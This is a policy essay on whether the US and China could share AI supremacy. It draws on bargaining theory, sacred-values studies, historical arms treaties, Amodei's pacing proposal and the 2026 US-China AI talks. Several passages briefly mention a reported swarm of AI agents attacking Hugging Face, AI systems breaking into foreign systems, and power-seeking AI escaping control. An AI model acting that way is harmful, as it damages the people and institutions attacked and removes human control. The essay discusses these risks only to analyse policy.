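Many scholars of international relations would say that race talk describes a rivalry that already exists. Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power, think that China's rise made a contest over technology inevitable. The United States and China also disagree about Taiwan, and both armies want AI. On this view, a government that stopped talking about a race would compete just as hard.

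Ducci and Lee, who study the American side of what they call the tech war, disagree. They argue that it results from changes in the dominant story Americans tell about China, since American policy had focused on trade and economic engagement for decades after Clinton took office. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks take a position somewhere in between. They find that the idea comes mostly from officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because it has both military and civilian uses. AI does have both uses, but critics in their review add that the cold war story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

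The realist reply explains convincingly why the two countries compete, and it fits RAND's finding that worry about China doesn't depend on familiarity with AI. It is less convincing about why they would see the competition as winner-take-all, because rivals compete over trade, territory and influence all the time without thinking that the loser will be powerless forever. Governments would come to believe that only if they had good evidence about the technology, which nobody has yet, or if somebody promoted the idea. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. In those cases, too, the rivalry was often real.

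### An experiment on accepting a division

None of these studies measures whether a government, or even a voter, would accept a negotiated division of AI supremacy. The closest is Zhang and Dafoe's question about giving up some American advantages, which leaves the number unspecified.

A better experiment would give everyone the same facts about AI and vary only the language. One group would read a neutral briefing that never mentioned a race. A second would read that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a third that democracies have a right to lead, which is the kind of claim Goddard's theory is really about. Everyone would then say which deals they would accept instead of an all-out race, with the deals leaving the United States anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. A person who refused even 90 per cent would be treating the prize as indivisible.

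The researchers would also tell half of each group that neither country could break the deal, and the other half that either could break it at any time. This would help separate Goddard's explanation from Powell's. If race talk made people refuse a deal that nobody could break, the talk itself would be making the prize harder to share. If people refused only breakable deals, the obstacle would be distrust, which race talk could be making worse.

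This design has six groups. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference in the effect of race talk between breakable and unbreakable deals would require about 800 people per group, or 4,800 in all, about a third as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

Recruiting the right people would be harder than recruiting enough of them, since governments sign treaties and voters only reward or punish those governments. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, so officials may not think like the public. Zhang and Dafoe planned to ask people in China about cooperation, but respondents there may be reluctant to contradict their government.

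A voter survey could still measure lock-in, because lock-in depends on what voters would punish. Researchers could describe a president who signs a deal to share the lead in AI, tell only some respondents that he had promised to win the race, and compare the share of each group that would still vote for him.

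## Can a stake called indivisible be reframed?

If race talk makes it hard for leaders to compromise, reframing the stake, or describing it in new terms, might make partial settlements acceptable. Governments have tried this with military supremacy, in cases closer to AI than Ireland or Jerusalem.

In the earlier bargaining example, A's leader would lose support worth 0.25 of the prize by signing a partial deal, so he needed at least 0.75, and B would concede only 0.7. If a new description of the deal cut his loss to 0.15, he could accept 0.65, and a settlement would be possible again. A costlier war would have the same effect under the old description, because it widens the bargaining range. So when a new description and a deal appear together, either the description or the cost of war may have made the difference.

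### Naval mastery as a ratio

From 1889 British policy was to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. In 1916 the United States began a building programme that could have given it the world's strongest fleet, and Japan soon had large plans of its own.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), many of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped too. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

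Only one country can rule the sea, but rivals can agree on any ratio of warship tonnage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set such a ratio and, in effect, also divided the sea itself. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new naval bases across much of the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power near its own coast. Japan's negotiators had wanted seven tons of warships for every ten American tons, and they accepted six partly because of this clause.

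The new words came after a change in what the three countries could afford. Britain had in effect given up mastery in March 1920, when the head of the Admiralty told Parliament that the navy should not be inferior to any other. The United States could outbuild Britain, which also owed it a great deal of money. Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy, and the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships it had ordered. American codebreakers had also solved Fearon's problem of private information by reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for six.

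Still, Hughes's proposal gave the negotiators a ratio that looked like a principle instead of an arbitrary demand, which cost pressure alone would not have done. He based 5:5:3 on the fleets as they stood, so the delegates could argue about whether one Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*, counted as finished. They let Japan keep it and allowed the other two navies extra ships to compensate.

The ratio also created a new grievance, because it made Japan's inferiority official and easy to measure. Many Japanese officers never accepted it. In 1930, after Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed through another treaty that extended the limits to smaller warships, a nationalist shot him. Japan demanded equality, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. So a quantity that diplomats had divided quite successfully became a question of status again, and many Japanese would accept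 nothing less than parity.

### From superiority to sufficiency

Richard Nixon campaigned for president in 1968 on a promise to restore clear-cut military superiority over the Soviet Union. A week after taking office, he told reporters that "sufficiency" was a better term than "superiority" or "parity". David Packard, his deputy defence secretary, reportedly said it was a good word to use in a speech but otherwise meant nothing.

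The administration later gave it some content. American forces had to be able to retaliate after any attack, leave the Soviet Union no reason to strike first in a crisis, and prevent it from being able to do far more damage to American cities than it would suffer itself. The United States also needed some defence against small or accidental launches. A country can pass all these tests with fewer missiles than its rival.

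In May 1972 Nixon, who had promised superiority, signed the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One limited missile defences. The other froze missile numbers for five years, at lower levels for the United States (1,054 land-based long-range missiles and up to 710 on submarines) than for the Soviet Union (about 1,600 and up to 950).

The Soviet build-up explains much of this. In 1965 the Soviet Union had roughly a quarter as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, and by about 1970 it had more. The two sides were more evenly matched than those counts suggest, because American missiles and bombers carried about twice as many warheads as the Soviet ones. Both governments also wanted to negotiate before Nixon chose his word. They had announced talks in July 1968, under President Johnson, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them.

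The vague word "sufficiency" probably helped Nixon win support for one agreement at home, since he never had to say that he had given up superiority. But it did not persuade the people who cared most about being ahead. Senator Henry Jackson got Congress to ask that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The next negotiators worked towards equal ceilings, and the Senate never voted on the treaty they produced in 1979.

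### A proposal made before parity

An earlier attempt to reframe nuclear weapons, made when one side was far ahead, failed. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. He presented the weapons as a common danger, telling the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

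Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each sequence protected the side that proposed it. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Rendall and colleagues warn that modern proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles.

Three cases are too few to show how much words matter, and Stalin might have refused any American plan. But they suggest that a leader accepts a share when staying ahead has become impossible or too expensive, and that new language then helps the leader choose the terms and defend them at home. Officials in Washington believe they are ahead on AI, and some expect the lead to grow, so they don't think they are in that position.

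### Offers of money and symbolic concessions

The admirals and presidents in these cases were bargaining over power, which most governments will give up if they get enough in return. Psychologists have studied sacred values, which people say they would not trade for anything. If AI supremacy were a sacred value, more favorable terms might make a deal less popular.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed the compromises in question, but 46 per cent of the settlers and 54 per cent of the students also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. The researchers classed these respondents as moral absolutists.

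The researchers then showed each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. Settlers, for example, read one of these:

- Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, and there would be two states.
- The deal would be the same, but the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The deal would be the same, but the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

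The third version added nothing material, since Israel would not have taken in any refugees under the basic deal either. Other participants read similar sets of offers. In one set, given to Palestinian students, the deal required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and the extra inducement was $1,000 a year for ten years for each Palestinian family.

Among people who opposed compromise without being absolutists, the extra inducement lowered anger and support for violent opposition. Among absolutists it raised both, even when the inducement was a life free of war instead of money. Absolutists reacted better when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice. This concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would feel intense anger or disgust. If half of them would have felt that way about the basic deal, about a third would after the concession. Among settlers,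 it cut the odds of strong support for violence to about a quarter of what they were under the basic deal.

Ginges and colleagues also found that symbolic concessions, though they reduced people's objections to a deal, did not seem to make people more confident that either side would carry it out. So a good reframing can remove one obstacle to a deal without solving the commitment problem.

Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, compared the public's answers with interviews of leaders involved in the conflict. Ginges and colleagues quote two such interviews from 2006. A Hamas spokesman said Israel should apologise for 1948 before the two sides negotiated over the right of return. A former Israeli general said Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Neither got what he asked for, and it is hard to know whether either would have signed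 an agreement if he had.

Sacred values can form quickly around a technology. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,418 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran. About 14 per cent said Iran should not give up its nuclear energy programme however great the benefits. All participants then read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would surrender their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused.

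For the 14 per cent, but no one else, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval and raised the anger they expected other Iranians to feel. Their answers didn't depend on whether they suspected that the deal was a trick. Dehghani and colleagues note that Iran's government had long defended the programme in sacred language, and that people who held the value tended to be closer to the regime. This fits Goddard's idea that leaders' claims shape what followers will accept, but people who already held the value may have been drawn to the regime's language.

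A second experiment with 579 Iranians asked about nuclear weapons instead of energy and found no such backfire. Dehghani and colleagues infer that the two programmes mean different things to Iranians, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Only 75 people in the second experiment held the sacred value, or about 25 for each version of the deal, which is too few to detect a modest effect. In a direct comparison of the two experiments, the difference fell short of significance for anger and was far from significant for approval.

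Both studies measure what people say about imaginary deals. Iran's government accepted a real one in 2015, agreeing to strict limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The text also recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so the deal combined a material reward with a symbolic concession on a stake that Iranian leaders had called inalienable. The deal failed because the United States withdrew in 2018.

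No comparable experiment on AI supremacy seems to exist. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, argues that paying off committed fighters could well backfire, but it allows that groups competing for power and resources may also calculate costs and benefits. The people who decide AI policy in Washington and Beijing look more like these groups than like committed fighters. If so, ordinary inducements such as chips and market access should still work on them.

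Symbolic concessions might help with the claim that democracies have a right to lead. The United States could publicly accept Xi's statement that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It could do this without giving up any chips, and it would remove the part of the American position that the Chinese Communist Party can't accept, but it would not make Beijing any safer from a much stronger United States.

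### A race nobody wins

A country that races to superintelligence might lose to its rival or start a war, which are old risks. Rendall and colleagues add the new risk that it might lose control of the system it builds, in which case "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses." If that is likely, the United States and China are competing for supremacy that neither would gain.

This changes what winning is worth without requiring anyone to value a share of supremacy. It also suggests that the two countries could share what they learn about keeping AI under control before they agree on anything else, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts included in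 the existing international forums on AI safety.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a lock on a Soviet warhead made an accident less likely without making the warhead more powerful, while methods that make an AI do what its owner wants also make it more useful to the owner, including for war. A government might therefore be more willing to share ways to detect disobedience in AI systems than ways to make them obey.

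This reframing has to persuade officials who think they can control what they build. Experts are divided on the risk. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The danger also has to seem large. With the values used earlier for safe supremacy, mutual restraint and disaster, a government would still race alone unless it put the chance of disaster above one in three.

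Even officials who believe in the danger might run the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could return, with governments accepting a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse. Another problem, which Rendall and colleagues don't discuss, is that a government convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable has a new reason to sabotage a rival that seems careless, so talk of a shared danger calms a dispute only if each side believes the other is also afraid.

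Warnings about losses sometimes change minds in long conflicts. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israelis, found that a concrete threat to democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious participants, but that information about losses did not affect all audiences equally. In Washington, the most important audience includes President Trump, who has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

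### Agreeing on a pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) shifts attention from who finishes first to how fast everyone goes. Speed is easy to divide, at least in principle, because two countries can both slow down.

Two developments changed his mind. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI increasingly helps build its successors. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he thinks more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He considered earlier calls for a pause premature, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

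Amodei sets out three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic has committed to doing this regardless of what its competitors decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

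According to the essay, coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and that he supports restricting chip exports to China and preventing the theft of American models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

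Amodei has therefore reframed the contest between American companies far more than the contest between countries. His plan would let OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together, as long as China stayed behind. To Beijing, this would look rather like the 5:5:3 ratio did to Tokyo, but without the clause on Pacific bases that made the ratio tolerable. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times describing the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. A complaint in a state-run newspaper isn't an official negotiating position, but the plan's terms make this one easy to predict.

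*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to Singapore's Straits Times, objects that Amodei's descriptions of China as authoritarian and a grave danger leave little room for talks. Falcucci would rather start from what both sides could lose, as in the SALT talks. That would be a better opening with Beijing. But Amodei also has to convince Americans that slowing down won't hand China the lead, and a softer description of China might make that harder. He can't easily use one framing in Washington and another in Beijing, because both governments read his essays.

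Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him, but Trump did not. According to A News, on the Sunday after the essay appeared, a day later, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks. He also said the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, and that he and Xi were going to get along.

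Trump's answer shows the limits of a reframing that still requires America to keep its lead. Amodei had agreed that America must stay ahead, so the two men disagreed only about whether slowing down would endanger that, and Trump could reject the proposal without questioning his own slogan. Altman's indirect reply, which Alberto describes as a hint that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead, at least offered him a different goal.

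In late November Amodei published a second essay, focused on American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence. A ban would keep anyone from gaining supremacy through it, but an American law could do so only in America.

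### Splitting supremacy into parts

Another approach is to treat AI supremacy as several separate issues. Countries compete over AI for military power and economic growth, but share an interest in safety. If they value these differently, they can trade.

Suppose A assigns 0.5 of the prize's value to military advantage, 0.3 to economic advantage and 0.2 to safety, meaning AI that stays under control. B assigns 0.3 to military advantage, 0.5 to economic advantage and 0.2 to safety. If A leads in military AI, B leads in economic uses and both have safe systems, each gets 0.7. That is more than either expected from war (0.5 for A and 0.3 for B), and more than the 0.6 each would get if they had safe systems and split the military and economic advantages evenly.

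Nobody seems to have proposed this exact division as a treaty, but some writers have divided the race in similar ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides it into computing power, models and applications. It estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, a lead of perhaps one to two years, and a corresponding advantage in models. China is more likely to dominate applications, because it is already ahead of America in most forms of advanced manufacturing. On this account, each country could end up ahead in something it cares about.

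In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He objects that talk of a race treats model quality as decisive and neglects energy, engineers, alliances and logistics. If some reply that AI will become powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant, he asks why they assume the United States will still control it.

The claim that AI supremacy is indivisible faces some difficulty. If AI is only moderately powerful, supremacy consists of ordinary advantages that governments can trade. If AI is overwhelmingly powerful, whoever builds it may not keep control of it. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could be both overwhelmingly powerful and obedient. Nobody can rule that out yet, but it is a narrower claim than "whoever wins AI wins".

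The harder objection is that the parts may not stay separate. If A's military lead let it seize the economic share later, B would expect to keep little more than safe AI, worth 0.2, and would prefer war, from which it expects 0.3. Factories and armies also use the same chips and models, so an economic concession is partly a military one, and vice versa. The Washington treaty had a milder version of this problem. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies shifted their competition to cruisers.

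Anyone who wants to divide the stake into parts therefore has to persuade defence officials that economic AI won't turn into military power, which they have good reason to doubt. Safety should be the easiest part for them to separate, since a rival whose AI stays under control is less dangerous in at least one way. Trump already separates it to some extent, because he can accept guardrails and still insist on winning. A negotiator could ask him for common safety tests without asking him to stop talking about winning.

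### Why each side suspects the other's words

A country that is behind gains most from the idea that the prize should be shared. Putin and Xi both condemned AI monopolies when their countries were behind. An American official can reasonably suspect that a call for "shared governance" is a request to wait until the other side catches up, and would presumably expect Beijing to drop the phrase once it was ahead.

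Front-runners who propose restraint meet a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown can protect whoever is in front, just as Baruch's plan would have left the United States with the only atomic bombs until the controls were working.

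Such suspicions don't prove that a proposal is bad. In the example with military and economic parts, both sides gain from the trade whoever suggests it. But if a follower would call for sharing whether it was sincere or only playing for time, a leader learns almost nothing from the call alone.

The leader learns more about a rival's sincerity from an offer that would hurt an insincere government. Suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance that its rival is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere rival would accept inspectors in its data centres nine times out of ten, and an insincere one two times out of ten. If the rival accepts, the leader should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is sincere from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent.

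Hughes's opening speech in 1921 was persuasive partly because he named the American ships he would scrap before he named anyone else's. Anthropic has made sacrifices too, by opening itself to outside evaluators and, according to Common Dreams, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. But those are a company's sacrifices, and they do nothing to reassure Beijing about the American government. Washington could do that by offering to limit its own largest training runs first. China has less computing power to give up, so access for inspectors may be its most convincing offer.

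## Do rivals still bargain while they call AI winner-take-all?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to give up as much as Hughes offered to in 1921. But they have talked about AI on and off since 2023, while American politicians were promising to win the AI race. If the rhetoric had made the whole subject impossible to share, the talks should have collapsed or never begun. Governments can talk for years without discussing what they are competing for, though, so what these two have been willing to discuss matters more than the fact that they met.

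### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

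When they met in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one point, that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. Two weeks later the United States tightened its chip controls again.

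Trump discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes the tensions around the summit, including a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

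When Xi visited Washington that September, the US and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to do so again by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

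The two governments announced their AI talks in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the American fact sheet calls the talks a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* points out, neither confirms nor denies that agreement. Presumably the negotiators settled one text and let each side choose the name. If the leaders' words had trapped them in the way Goddard describes, a dispute over the name might have held up the rest.

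On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He was describing what he expected from the next summit, and he added that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

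Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad, and the rule was meant to close that route. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Despite winner-take-all claims about AI, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In China's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that this account describes no agreed safety mechanism.

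The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC more specifically that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Treasury secretary's interview is therefore the main evidence that the agreement exists.

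Trump told reporters the same day that super intelligence (SI) "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

By the end of November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. China had announced export controls on certain robots, to take effect on 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, cites a Reuters report that controls on some AI products would follow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and AI regulation was among the expected topics.

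### What they discuss and what they withhold

The subjects divide fairly neatly according to whether an agreement would change who is ahead.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | Would a firm agreement change who leads? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Both governments agreed to set up a channel | No |
| Testing methods | Bessent expected an exchange | Hardly |
| Human command of weapons | Both agreed on nuclear decisions in 2024; Bessent reports a wider understanding | Perhaps a little, by slowing the faster army |
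| Chips | The United States decides what to sell | Yes |
| Pace of development | Neither side has offered to slow down | Yes, if one side slows more |
| Relative position | No talks | Yes |

Incident warnings are useful because AI systems can now cause damage abroad that no government ordered. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington was behind it. Washington might prevent retaliation by saying it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker wants surprise.

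The details of the channel therefore matter, but Berkowitz reports that it isn't clear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to report. The channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

Rules on human command have a similar gap. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a person could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, one signature could cover a thousand drone attacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure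 could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Requiring confirmation of each strike would slow such an army down. It would also be hard to verify, because outsiders can't tell whether the officer who confirmed a strike really made the decision.

Chips are a partial exception to the subjects the governments keep out of negotiations. The United States sells China some chips under licence, up to Nvidia's H200, and refuses to sell better ones, so it already treats computing power as a matter of degree. It has also made concessions on export controls, though in trade talks. Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronics.

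Such trades may be getting harder, because Washington has less to offer if China doesn't want the chips America is willing to sell. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. According to KJZZ, Trump wanted to sell only "older chips" and said he would accept selling none, though he pointed out that China would then make its own.

Neither government has offered to negotiate the pace of AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. China's refusal is less explicit, but its list of September's agreements, as summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes pandas and shipping tolls but not the speed of AI development. China has not offered to slow down, and Amodei's proposal to pace frontier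 development would have left it behind.

### Slogans for voters

Winner-take-all talk may be meant for voters at home and hardly restrict what leaders do abroad. Trump is good evidence for this reading. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead, and two months later he announced guardrails with Xi. His slogan barely changed in between, apart from the new name for AI, but his situation did. His party had lost both houses of Congress, and KJZZ mentions a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

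The timing also counts against the idea that the rhetoric blocks talks. Trump's administration published its "Winning the Race" plan in July 2025, and over the next year and a half the US and Chinese governments agreed on more about AI than they had under Biden and Xi. Alarming events may have produced both the rhetoric and the agreements, so the rhetoric probably didn't help, but it can't have done much to prevent the meetings.

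The weakness of this reading is that Trump hasn't yet had to give up anything his slogan promises. A president can say that whoever wins AI wins and agree to warn China about accidents without contradicting himself. In the earlier example, A's leader lost support at home by signing a partial deal, but Trump hasn't signed anything his opponents could call second place.

He would test the limit by accepting something that reduced the American lead, such as an equal cap on the largest training runs. If he signed that, declared victory and lost little support, the slogan would turn out to constrain him little. If members of Congress stopped him by quoting his own promises, Goddard's lock-in would look real. Some of the pressure on him over chips already comes from the other party. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, says in The Straits Times' *Xi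 embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls once the new Congress took office in January.

### Everything except the lead

A second interpretation is that the rhetoric rules out bargaining only over the lead itself. This fits Bessent's remarks to CNBC that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan similarly interprets American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping Washington's technological advantage.

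This describes the talks well, but it doesn't follow that rhetoric caused the pattern, as the nuclear case illustrates. In Shenzhen the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The same Global Times article argues that China can't yet fairly join talks on the size of arsenals, because its own is much smaller than the other two. China can object to those talks without believing that nuclear supremacy is impossible to share. A country that is behind and catching up has an ordinary reason to refuse a limit that would keep it behind, and it would have the same reason to refuse a ratio for AI.

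The United States has a different ordinary reason to hold back, since officials who expect the American lead to grow see no need to bargain part of it away yet. They could refuse to discuss it for that reason even if no politician had ever called AI a race.

The November chip rule shows how hard the causes are to separate. It came out soon after a spying scandal drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with China, and officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the American government, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A government might also restrict remote access because it fears what the Chinese military would do with the computing power. Race rhetoric may have made the rule easier to defend, but an administration that never used the word "race" could have issued it.

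The best evidence that the lead itself is indivisible would be a government rejecting a generous offer. Suppose Beijing offered to admit inspectors to its data centres and accept an equal cap on training runs, in return for access to better chips. If Washington refused because it thought the inspections wouldn't catch cheating, the obstacle would more likely be distrust. If it accepted that the inspections would work but refused because America must be first, it would be much closer to treating the lead as indivisible. So far neither government has made an offer that would force the other to give its reasons.

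### Talks that cost nothing

The remaining possibility is that the talks are too limited to count as bargaining over AI supremacy. Rivals can agree on a warning channel without sharing the prize. Suppose A expects 0.6 of the prize and B expects 0.4, and a channel would save each of them 0.02 by preventing accidents. Both would agree to the channel even if they thought the prize could not be divided.

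So the channel is weak evidence that the two governments would accept some division of the lead. Suppose an observer puts the chance that they would at 50 per cent. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they would set up a channel if they would accept a division, and an 80 per cent chance if they wouldn't. Seeing the channel should then raise his estimate to only 53 per cent. An agreed quota for advanced chips would be much stronger evidence. If he thought a quota had a 30 per cent chance in the first case and a 3 per cent chance in the second, seeing one should raise his estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

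The understanding on military AI has no published text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. On the same trip where he agreed to joint guardrails, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to substantively change relations between the two countries.

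For now this is the most convincing of the three readings, because it needs the fewest assumptions. The governments have agreed where they give up almost nothing by doing so, which they would do under almost any theory of why the lead is hard to share. Even thin agreements have some value, though. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that the two sides may want to start with easy subjects to build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but the idea applies to AI too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, later agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and signed their first limits on missiles in 1972. That history gives some hope, though the hotline may have had little to do with the later limits, and the Soviet Union had drawn level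 in missile numbers by then.

Miami could show whether the talks are making progress. A written agreement that listed which incidents require a warning and how soon, or that defined human involvement in a way that ruled out a weapon one government wants, would commit both to something they could later break. Another promise to meet would require nothing of them. The channel may face a harder test sooner, the next time one country's AI system breaks into something in the other and the first country's government has to decide whether to admit it.
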